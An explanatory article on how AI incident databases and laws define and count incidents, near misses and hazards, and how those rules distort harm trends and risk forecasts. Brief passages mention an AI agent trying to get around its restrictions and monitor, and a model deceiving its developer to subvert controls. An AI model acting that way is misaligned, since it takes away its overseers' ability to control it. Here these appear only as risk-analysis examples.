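# How counting rules for AI incidents shape harm statistics and risk forecasts

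## What an AI incident count measures

An AI incident count is a tally of events in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, came close to causing it. Most of the numbers in circulation come from two public databases. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Journalists and researchers use the totals to judge whether AI is doing more harm than it used to, and forecasters extrapolate the trends. Both uses depend on each database's criteria for an incident, and those criteria differ.

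The most quoted figures come from *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the yearly report on AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The chapter reports 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The annual number had stayed under 100 until 2022. For AIM, the chapter reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month moving average of 326 a month. The United Nations University (UNU) repeated the 2024 and 2025 AIID totals as evidence that trust in AI is falling behind its abilities, and Booth (2026), writing in TIME, used AIID's growth to show that the technology's potential for harm had become clearer.

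The 2025 figure shows only that AIID's editors had accepted 362 events from that year by the day someone counted them. The AI Index series starts in 2012, eight years before the database opened, so it must sort incidents by when they happened, not when they were entered. Its totals for past years therefore change as editors add old incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that AIID added in May, June and July 2026. At least 37 of them are dated 2025, which alone would raise that year's total to about 400. Another tally for 2025, which TechRound took from the news site Cybernews, was 346. Stanford HAI gives AIID's "stable incident records" as a reason for relying on it, but warns in the next footnote that totals for past years keep changing. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) includes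 the same warning.

This drift can't explain the rise from 2024 to 2025, since editors have had less time to add incidents from 2025. If anything, the true gap between the two AIID totals is wider than the AI Index shows. But a larger total can have several causes besides more dangerous AI, and identifying them requires knowing how events get recorded.

### How an event enters each record

AIID relies on people to submit articles about AI systems going wrong. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most were news articles, with some legal filings, academic papers and social media posts. An editor decides whether each source describes a specific event, whether an AI system helped cause it, and whether harm or near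 harm followed. If the event is already in AIID, the editor adds the source to the existing entry as another report. Otherwise, the editor opens a new incident with its own number. Atherton and McGregor (2026) stress in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records public allegations and does not rule on whether they are true.

AIM uses software instead of such an editor in its daily routine. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM takes the events that touch on AI, about 1,000 a day. Under the method in use since November 2024, language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, first from a summary and then from the individual articles.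 The most common label among the articles becomes the event's label. Another model checks whether the event matches one already in AIM. The software gathers articles on an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to enter as a separate event.

The two methods produce records of very different size. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in AIID, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, or 14,530 entries in all. By 3 December 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards together. The nearest later figure for AIID is from late September, when the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was Incident 1697. The total is probably a little lower than 1,697, because the numbering still includes entries that editors have merged into others.

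Anyone quoting an AIM figure therefore has to check whether it includes hazards. Stanford HAI's monthly series excludes them, while the total at the top of AIM's page includes them. In spring, hazards made up more than a third of the record.

A third public record, the AIAAIC Repository, has a wider scope because it collects "incidents and controversies" around AI, algorithms and automation. The EU's AI Act and a Californian statute require certain AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, and a New York law will do so from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues note, however, that none of the three laws requires the authorities to publish the reports.

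### The basic terms

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They adopted their own, which covers both harm and near misses. Without an agreed definition, it helps to have separate names for the things a record might include or exclude.

Realised harm is harm that has happened. In March 2026, for example, a delivery robot reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. A near miss is an event that could readily have caused harm but did not. In August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic, but nothing hit it. The AI Incident Database (AIID) calls such events near harm and counts them as incidents.

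The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and AIM applies the term broadly. In the first days of December 2026, the monitor labelled as hazards both an AI-driven cyberattack that Greek ministries had fended off and a set of interviews in which Elon Musk warned of human extinction. AIID's nearest equivalent is the "issue", an alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or be detected. For example, a paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack would be an issue. AIID counts a near miss such as the Zoox one as an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it would be a hazard because no harm resulted.

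A test failure is harmful or unintended behaviour during an evaluation, a training run or a trial, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm in a conversation with a safety tester. An undeployed system is one that its developer has not released to customers or the public, even if the developer's own staff use it. AIID's Incident 1471 concerns an internal agent at Meta whose advice allegedly exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees. If the allegation is true, an undeployed system did harm during ordinary work, not a test, so a rule about test failures and a rule about undeployed systems can give different results for the same event.

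Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, a much greater improvement than in the number of deaths alone, because the industry has grown so much. The reporting rate is the share of qualifying events that reach a record. If a hundred families lose money to scammers with cloned voices and three of the cases end up in the database, the reporting rate is 3%.

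### Three quantities in one number

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw incident count combines how often use of an AI system causes harm, how much the system is used, and how much of the harm gets reported. The count is roughly the product of the three. If it rises by 50%, the systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them 50% more, or reporters and editors may be catching more of the harm. All three factors could also change at once, in different directions.

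An incident count can rise because one person searched for more cases. At least fifteen of the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton, who edits the database, said that reports of manipulated media around the country's election led him to read the local press and work backwards through older cases. He warned readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, and it is hard to see how anyone could have told from the totals alone whether harm had increased or only the searching had.

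AIM draws its incidents from the news, so its counts may rise because the press writes more about AI. To check this, the OECD has divided the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related events in the news. An OECD presentation showed a stable share while the absolute number of incidents rose, and the monitor's own page now reports a fall in that share. Much of AIM's growth has therefore kept pace with the growth of AI coverage in general. The share is useful, but it is not a harm rate, because news volume is a poor proxy for AI use. A wave of stories about chip shares or data centres, for example, would lower the share without making anyone safer. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD's own paper on the data, presents its patterns as patterns of coverage, which seems the right way to read them.

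Stanford HAI gives some weight to AIID and AIM both rising steeply despite their different methods. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two probably draw on many of the same news stories. A survey in the same chapter, which the AI Index ran with the consultancy McKinsey, avoids relying on press coverage by asking business leaders directly. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey had no respondents in China and covers only incidents managers know about, but its results suggest that incidents increased at organisations already affected and did not spread to new ones. Neither database's total could show this pattern.

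Mengesha and colleagues also tried to estimate the three quantities separately for one kind of harm, in which a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it when a US user turns to it for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For exposure, they started with OpenAI's published figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied it to estimates of weekly US users across all chatbots, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. For harm, they used OpenAI's evaluations of its successive models to estimate the share of bad responses at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

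| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
| Estimated conversations at risk (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harm per conversation at risk | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

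On these estimates, the total harm from chatbots to people in crisis grew much less than the number of database entries, and the average conversation became safer. The rest of the growth in entries came from increased reporting, with AIID holding about one entry per million harmful conversations in 2024 and three per million in 2025. Someone with only the databases would have concluded instead that chatbots were becoming far more dangerous to people in crisis.

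The estimates are rough because they apply one company's data to a whole industry, including the companion apps popular with teenagers. OpenAI also measured its response rates on deliberately challenging conversations, so the 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. In Mengesha and colleagues' own model of the uncertainty, their reading that use rose while harm per use fell had a 59% probability, compared with 10% for both rising and 32% for no clear classification. The question is not settled, and better data from other companies could still show that harm per use rose. The exercise does show that a sixfold rise in entries is compatible with falling risk per use. Atherton and McGregor accordingly ask researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure.

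Of the twelve matching AIID entries for 2025, six described individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were composite accounts of a general pattern. Removing duplicates and composite accounts from AIM's 77 left three individual cases, compared with one the year before. The two AIID entries for 2024 represented two people. The software that Mengesha and colleagues used estimated that the twelve for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two of the composite accounts. Excluding safety tests would have cut AIID's 2025 count from twelve to nine, and also excluding composite accounts would have left six, even though the same harms had occurred.

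## How a counting rule changes a total and a trend

Leaving the three safety tests out of AIID's chatbot entries changes the trend as well as the total. Without them, entries grew 4.5-fold from 2024 to 2025 instead of sixfold.

Sort the events that could enter a record into classes, such as harms, near misses and test failures. Each class adds roughly this many entries in a year:

inclusion × reporting rate × events per unit of exposure × exposure

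The recorded count is the sum of these products over all the classes. Inclusion is 1 if the counting rule admits the class and 0 otherwise. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the other three factors. Inclusion differs from those three because an editor or a legislator chooses it.

The formula treats every event as a single entry and depends on editors being able to tell the classes apart, which they sometimes can't. If a robotaxi brakes just short of a lorry and frightens its passenger, one editor may record it as a near miss and another as a psychological harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between an incident and a near miss among the field's unsettled questions.

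Each class also has its own exposure. For harms and near misses, exposure is the amount of real use. For test failures, it is the number of tests that developers and outside evaluators run. Dividing a mixed total by users or miles therefore doesn't give a meaningful rate, because the test failures in it don't depend on either.

### One set of events, several growth rates

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe two years in which every class of event grew, but at very different speeds.

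| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 100 | 120 | 20% |
| Near misses | 50 | 100 | 100% |
| Test failures | 20 | 200 | 900% |
| Total, harms only | 100 | 120 | 20% |
| Total, harms and near misses | 150 | 220 | 47% |
| Total, all three classes | 170 | 420 | 147% |

Three editors who knew about all of these events and each correctly applied a different counting rule would publish growth of 20%, 47% and 147%.

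A total's growth rate is the average of its classes' growth rates, weighted by each class's share of the first year's total. When harms and near misses are counted together, harms make up two thirds of the first year's total and grew by 20%, while near misses make up one third and grew by 100%, so the total grew by 47%. Under the widest rule, test failures make up only 12% of the first year's total, but they grew by 900% and so contribute 106 of the 147 percentage points of growth.

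A wider rule produces faster growth only when the classes it adds grow faster than the total they join. If test failures had stayed at 20, the widest total would have risen by 41%, less than the 47% rise for harms and near misses.

Each category's share of the total also changes from year to year. By year 2, test failures are almost half of the widest total. Suppose that in year 3 harms double to 240, near misses stay at 100, and test failures fall to 100 because developers run half as many tests. The widest total then rises only 5%, from 420 to 440, even though harms doubled.

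The largest distortion comes from switching rules between the two years. An editor who counted only harms in year 1 and all three classes in year 2 would publish totals of 100 and then 420, a rise of 320%. The reverse switch would give 170 and then 120, a fall of 29%, although every class grew.

Someone who knows about the switch might try to repair the series with a conversion factor. In year 2, the widest count is 3.5 times the harm-only count. Multiplying the first year's 100 harms by 3.5 gives 350, and growth from 350 to 420 is 20%. The true first-year figure under the wide rule was 170, so the repaired series hides most of the growth in near misses and test failures. A single conversion factor works only if the mix of classes was the same in both years. Otherwise, someone has to recount the earlier year under the new rule.

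### When the reporting rate changes

A constant reporting rate does not affect the growth rate. If a tenth of all harms are recorded each year, a rise from 1,000 harms to 1,200 appears as a rise from 100 entries to 120, and both are increases of 20%. Epidemiologists rely on this. *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease* (2015), a study of 20 outbreaks, notes that it should be possible to estimate growth correctly as long as reported cases stay a roughly constant proportion of true infections. Mengesha and colleagues make the same argument for AI incidents, provided the measurement method stays fixed.

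A change in the reporting rate distorts the recorded trend. Suppose there are 1,000 true harms each year, and that 10% of them are recorded in the first year and 15% in the second. The count rises from 100 to 150, an increase of 50%, even though the true number of harms stayed the same. More generally, the recorded growth factor is the true growth factor multiplied by the ratio of the later reporting rate to the earlier one, here 1 × 1.5. Epidemic case counts are distorted in the same way when testing expands. *A quantitative compendium of COVID-19 epidemiology* (2020) suggests using other data, such as deaths, to compensate.

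AI has few equivalents of a death count. Self-driving cars come closest, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID had at most four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, and at most 0.199 after allowing for delays of up to six months.

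If the reporting rate had been constant, the two series should have risen and fallen together more closely than they did. Part of the mismatch must be chance, since monthly counts between zero and four fluctuate regardless of reporting. A few of AIID's incidents also took place outside California. Even so, the comparison does not support the assumption that AIID has captured a steady share of events from month to month.

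Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage reports to account for exposure. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the raw number of incidents was flat, but incidents per million miles fell. The evidence for a real decline is weak, because a trend at least that strong would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.274).

Even constant reporting rates don't cancel out of a growth calculation when the total combines classes with different rates. Take the invented figures for harms and near misses, and suppose that half of all harms but only a twentieth of near misses were recorded in both years. The true number of harms then rose from 200 to 240, and the true number of near misses from 1,000 to 2,000. The combined total grew by 87%, but the recorded total grew by only 47%, because most of the missing events are near misses, which grew faster. This problem probably affects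 any record that includes near misses, since they often leave no evidence, while injuries lead to hospital bills and lawsuits.

Under-reporting also affects forecasters who fit a whole series with a statistical model in which the number of cases in one period depends on the number in the period before. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) shows that ignoring under-reporting leads them to underestimate that dependence, and that the error grows as under-reporting gets worse. This happens even when the reporting rate is constant, because randomly missing cases add noise that makes the link between one period and the next harder to detect.

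### When safety improves

Better safety can turn harms into near misses without reducing the total number of events. In another invented example, an AI system causes 100 harms and 50 near misses in a year, and luck prevents the harm in all 50 near misses. The developer then adds an automatic emergency stop. The next year, the same 150 dangerous situations occur, but the stop works in 40 of those that would have injured someone.

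| Counting rule (invented example) | Before the stop | After the stop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms only | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| Near misses only | 50 | 90 | +80% |
| Harms and near misses | 150 | 150 | none |
| Harms and near misses, except where a built-in safeguard worked | 150 | 110 | −27% |

A harm-only count shows the full benefit of the stop. A combined count stays the same, because it measures how often the system gets into danger, which the stop did not change. If the rule excludes events stopped by built-in safeguards, as AIID's definition of near harm does, the 40 events disappear from the record. The total falls, but it does not show that the system still gets into danger as often as before, or how much now depends on the stop.

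The near-miss count is the hardest of the four to interpret. Here it rose by 80% because the system became safer, but it would have risen just as much if the system had got into 40 more dangerous situations and avoided harm by luck each time. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) calls such events inherently ambiguous, since each is evidence of risk, because something went wrong, and of safety, because no accident followed. Knowing the number of harmful incidents as well helps. In the example, the share of dangerous situations that ended in harm fell from two thirds to 40%, which suggests that the stop worked. But that share would also fall if people began to report more near misses.

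Testing moves events in a similar way. A developer who finds a fault before release may prevent a hundred harms and record one test failure. If the counting rule includes test failures, the count goes up by one and doesn't show the harms prevented. The tenfold rise in test failures in the first example could mean that AI systems had become much worse, or that developers had run ten times as many tests on systems that were no worse than before.

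### What a record with no catastrophes allows

A record may contain none of the events that worry many forecasters most, which leaves no entries to extrapolate from. A count of zero still limits how large the risk can plausibly be, though it doesn't mean the risk is zero.

Suppose that each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of ending in catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would give a record with no catastrophes less than 5% of the time. For large *n*, the highest remaining value is about −ln(0.05)/*n*, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) sets out. Since −ln(0.05) is about 2.996, the upper 95% confidence bound on *p* after *n* trials without a catastrophe is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

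The rule is popular in medicine, where doctors often have to judge the safety of something that has not yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths in a series of keyhole operations on more than 30 patients.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new X-ray contrast agent that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The upper bound on its rate of serious reactions is 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent's known rate was 0.15%, so the new agent could still cause serious reactions twelve times as often.

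The bound is not a best estimate. Winkler and colleagues argue that people usually know something before the trials begin and should use it. In their example, a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the doctor's estimate of the risk should fall to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%. The result depends heavily on the initial judgement, which is a problem for forecasters who want to rely on the data alone. This dependence is hard to avoid. Winkler and colleagues show that supposedly neutral starting assumptions also lead to very different answers when the count is zero.

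They also warn against treating the bound as the cautious choice. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the upper bound for the false alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%, so the seemingly cautious number made the danger look smaller. A forecaster could make the same error by using an upper bound for an old AI system's risk as the baseline for judging a new one.

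One difficulty in applying the rule to AI is that the bound applies to each trial, and the number of trials is growing. If a billion chatbot conversations have led to no catastrophe, the bound is three catastrophes per billion conversations. That allows for an average of up to three in the next billion conversations and thirty in the next ten billion.

The conversations are not independent either. Millions of them use the same model, so one hidden flaw could affect them all at once, and a billion conversations may provide much less evidence than a billion independent trials. Developers also replace their models every few months, and an old model's clean record may be weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

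The bound also depends on what share of events reach the record. If only a tenth of catastrophes would be recorded, the bound becomes ten times as high. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with a city that can be more confident burglary is rare if 99% of residents have reported no burglary than if only 10% have. The press would be unlikely to miss a disaster that killed many people, but it might miss AI's part in it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI contributed, even when other sources confirm that it did. When a clinical study finds no cases of harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. AI incident records rarely contain enough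 information to answer such questions.

For this reason, drug regulators advise companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from spontaneous reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If the side effect never appeared in the trials, companies should instead apply the rule of three to the number of people in those trials. This can overstate the risk, but the number of people is known.

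### From precursors to harm

Because forecasters can infer so little from a count of zero, they look for more frequent events that sometimes lead to the one they care about. The National Academy of Engineering uses the word "precursors" for the conditions, events and sequences that lead up to accidents. Near misses are one kind, and some test failures may be another.

Counting near misses is attractive largely for statistical reasons. Suppose a type of system causes four serious accidents and 200 near misses in an average year. Chance alone will often move the number of accidents by two in either direction, or 50%, so it would take years to notice that the risk had risen by a quarter. The number of near misses typically varies by chance by about 14, or 7%, so a rise of a quarter would stand out quickly. Road engineers have long counted near-collisions for this reason. *The Swedish Traffic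 Conflict Technique* (2018), a manual for observers at junctions, notes that the number of accidents at a given place varies from year to year even when traffic conditions don't change. Precursors can also improve estimates of how often a rare event happens, according to *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013), which demonstrates its method on the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster.

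The number of accidents equals the number of precursors, such as near misses, multiplied by the share of precursors that turn into accidents. A forecaster who counts precursors therefore needs to know something about that share. If the share is known, the forecaster can calculate the number of accidents. At one accident for every 50 near misses, for example, 200 near misses imply four accidents. If the share is unknown but stable, the forecaster can still work out the trend, because accidents double when near misses double. If the share is neither known nor stable, the forecaster can work out neither the number of accidents nor the trend. For example, near misses could double while accidents stayed flat if better safeguards had halved the share.

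According to the Swedish manual, as quoted in *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018), it is theoretically possible to calculate accidents from conflicts if the relation between the severity and the frequency of events is known. However, *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports that the correlation between near misses and crashes varies with the setting, the study design and the threshold for a near miss. It concludes that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking situations by danger but not for estimating how many crashes to expect.

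The threshold for a near miss is a counting rule too. Suppose an editor widens the definition, and 800 milder events a year join the original 200. If there are still four accidents, the ratio of accidents to near misses drops from one in 50 to one in 250, and a forecaster who kept using the old ratio would predict 20 accidents. A change in reporting has the same effect. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, so the ratio a forecaster calculates today would probably shift as soon as someone built one.

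Repeated precursors without an accident can also mislead the people who work with them. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the orbiter on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs. According to the National Academy of Engineering's account of the investigation, the safe returns led NASA's staff to treat the strikes as normal. By the rule of three, about 65 harmless strikes were still consistent with a nearly 5% chance that the next one would destroy the orbiter.

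The same calculation shows that forecasts of events that have never happened can be circular. Suppose a year's record contains 200 precursors and no catastrophes. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/200 on the share of precursors that become catastrophes. Multiplying this by 200 precursors a year gives an upper bound of three catastrophes a year, the same bound we would get from a year without catastrophes if we had no data on precursors. Counting precursors improves the forecast only if there is other evidence about the share that become catastrophes.

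Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries estimate the probability of a rare accident by breaking it into steps and estimating the probability of each one, a method known as probabilistic risk assessment. If an AI agent's access controls fail in one task out of 10, and the system that monitors it fails in one out of 50, both should fail in one task out of 500, provided the failures are independent. Each failure is common enough to measure, even if no one has yet seen them together. But if half of the tasks that defeat the monitor also defeat the access controls, both will fail in one task out of 100. The National Academy of Engineering recommends checking such assumptions against the precursors that people observe. Jackson and colleagues found that most current models of AI risk assume independence, and that this is rarely justified.

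Some researchers extrapolate from tests instead. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to draw a harmful response from a model, then uses the most dangerous queries to forecast how the risk grows when the model faces far more queries after release. The forecast can cover billions of queries, more than anyone could test. But it relies on the test queries resembling those that users will later send, so it too assumes that a relationship measured in the past will hold in future.

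That assumption is harder to defend for AI than for road junctions or reactors. Jackson and colleagues argue that rapid gains in ability can suddenly change the probabilities of harm, and that the outcome depends heavily on how people deploy and use a system. An agent that tries and fails to get around its restrictions is a precursor today. If its successor is better at getting around them, the number of attempts could stay the same while successes rose sharply, and a forecaster who tracked only attempts would miss the increase.

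## What the written rules include and leave out

Many rules for recording AI incidents require harm, so forecasters will find few records of an AI agent's failed attempts to get around its restrictions. OECD work from 2023 and 2024 found that databases and regulations varied significantly on whether near misses qualify and whether an incident requires actual harm, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), and the current texts still differ.

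### The definitions side by side

AIID's definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Atherton and McGregor set a low threshold for harm in their guide for editors. A court filing that a lawyer had to correct or an unjustified account suspension can qualify, but ordinary annoyance with a product does not.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. An AI hazard is one in which the development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to" an incident. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) classes near misses as hazards. It lists harm to physical and mental health, critical infrastructure, property, communities and the environment, as well as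 breaches of human rights and of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights.

AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, includes any event that "causes or potentially causes harm", provided it is also sudden, becomes public and takes the form of a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". A hiring algorithm that has quietly rejected women for years fits this definition poorly, though AIAAIC might still include it in the repository as a controversy.

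The laws define only serious events. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report anything else.

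California's law, SB 53, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
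- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Presumably the harm must reach the same scale for such a risk to count as having materialised, but the statute does not say so explicitly.

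New York's RAISE Act has the same four-part definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final text on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026).

These thresholds differ so much that even a death may count under one rule and not another. Suppose a teenager dies after a chatbot encouraged him to harm himself. AIID's editors and anyone applying the OECD's definition would record an incident. The death could also be a serious incident under the AI Act, which covers indirect causes. It would almost certainly not be a critical safety incident in California or New York, because the developer had not lost control of the model and the harm was far below the catastrophic threshold. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not count in those states either unless someone got hurt.

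The definitions also cannot be ranked from narrow to wide. AIID's includes near misses, which the OECD's definition of an incident leaves out. But Perset and Aranda note that developing an AI system can do harm before anyone deploys it, as when a company infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. That could count as an incident under the OECD's definition, though AIID's editors would probably reject it because their guide excludes stories in which AI is merely the destination for the data.

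### AIID's inclusion test

AIID's rules are the most detailed of the five. Version 2 of the guide, dated 1 October 2026, gives editors five questions to ask about a submission:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is an AI system identifiable?
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

A general trend or a criticism of a whole technology fails the first question. The second is easier to pass, because the source only has to establish that AI was involved, not which model. For the third, editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Suppose a company's AI programme exposes employees' data because of badly configured access controls. Editors exclude this event, because the controls would probably have exposed the data without the AI system.

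The fourth question excludes most service outages, however many people complain, but it would admit an outage that interrupts emergency care. The fifth requires at least one source that supports the essential facts, and editors may later remove an entry if the claim that AI was involved proves unfounded.

Some of these distinctions depend on what people did after the AI system made its mistake. AIID's editors count an incident when a chatbot invents a legal precedent and a lawyer files it with a court, but normally not when the lawyer notices the error in a private draft. A fall in such entries could therefore mean that chatbots invent fewer precedents or that lawyers have become better at checking them.

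A chain of events counts as near harm only if it could readily have produced harm and something "independent of the system" prevented it. For example, it is near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. It usually isn't near harm if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is part of the system.

It is hard to decide where the system ends. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows. A passer-by who unplugs the system is clearly outside it, but the guide does not settle whether a safety driver hired by the company to take over from a self-driving car is also outside the system or is one of its safeguards. If editors treated safety drivers as safeguards, many of the closest calls in self-driving trials would not count as near harm under the general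 rule.

The guide's rule for self-driving cars, however, is broader. An unsafe manoeuvre usually counts as an incident, and editors don't have to identify what prevented a crash. A robotaxi that swerves into the wrong lane and corrects itself may therefore count, while a factory robot that corrects itself usually won't. Comparisons of the two industries in AIID need to account for this difference.

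Under the separate rule for security, a weakness that no one has exploited is generally classed as an issue. A failed attack can count as near harm if it had a real target and came close to doing damage, but editors are not supposed to count every probe that a defence blocks.

The guide also lists types of material that editors should normally exclude:

- thought experiments and forecasts
- general criticism of a technology without identified harm
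- benchmark failures, errors and invented facts that stay inside testing or private drafting
- proof-of-concept attacks that led to neither harm nor credible near harm
- routine downtime and inconvenience
- stories in which AI plays no causal part
- aggregate claims that no one can trace to particular events

Editors may still accept an excluded type of source if it documents a concrete event that passes the causal and harm tests. They may also depart from the guide's other rules when following them would make a record less accurate or fair. This flexibility is sensible for an archive, but it means outsiders can't reproduce the total from the written rules alone.

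### Six cases under every rule

The table applies the definitions to six cases, most adapted from AIID's guide. It assumes that no one was physically injured or lost money and that each case had no other consequences. "Open" means the wording supports more than one answer.

| Case | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously | Incident | Hazard | Incident, if it becomes public | No | No |
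| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Usually no | Open, probably a hazard | Open | No | No |
| A bank employee stops a transfer to a scammer who used a cloned voice | Incident, if well documented | Open: hazard or incident | Open | Open, probably no | No |
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody uses | Usually no (issue or product error) | Open | Probably no | No | No |
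| An evaluation before release produces a dangerous result | Usually no | Hazard | Open | No | Open for some deception, otherwise no |
| A paper shows a weakness that nobody has exploited | No (issue) | Probably a hazard | Probably no | No | No |

If each of these six events happened once in a year, AIID would add two incidents. Under the OECD's definitions, at most one would count as an incident and up to six as hazards. Under AIAAIC's, between one and four would count as incidents. The authorities in Brussels, Sacramento and New York would probably hear of none of them. Mengesha and colleagues describe the definitions of AIID and AIM as slightly different, which is fair for events in which someone was hurt, but the difference is large for these six.

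The OECD's description leaves open whether the robot that stops itself counts as a hazard. Perset and Aranda describe near misses as events that could have led to an incident and make no exception for safeguards, so the more natural reading is that the robot's dangerous movement was a hazard. But one could argue that a robot with a reliable emergency stop was never plausibly going to hurt anyone.

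That reading affects trends. In the earlier invented emergency-stop example, a record using the OECD's definitions would show fewer incidents and more hazards, while one using AIID's general rule would show only a smaller total.

It is unclear whether the blocked scam counts as an incident, because harm may already have occurred by the time the bank steps in. Perset and Aranda include psychological harm under health, so the scam may count once a mother has heard her daughter's cloned voice begging for ransom money. The AI Act requires more serious harm to health, but it also covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, even without injury or financial loss. Cloning someone's voice without permission might qualify. Even then, the duty to report might not apply, because it falls mainly on companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical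 devices, and a general voice-cloning tool would not normally be one.

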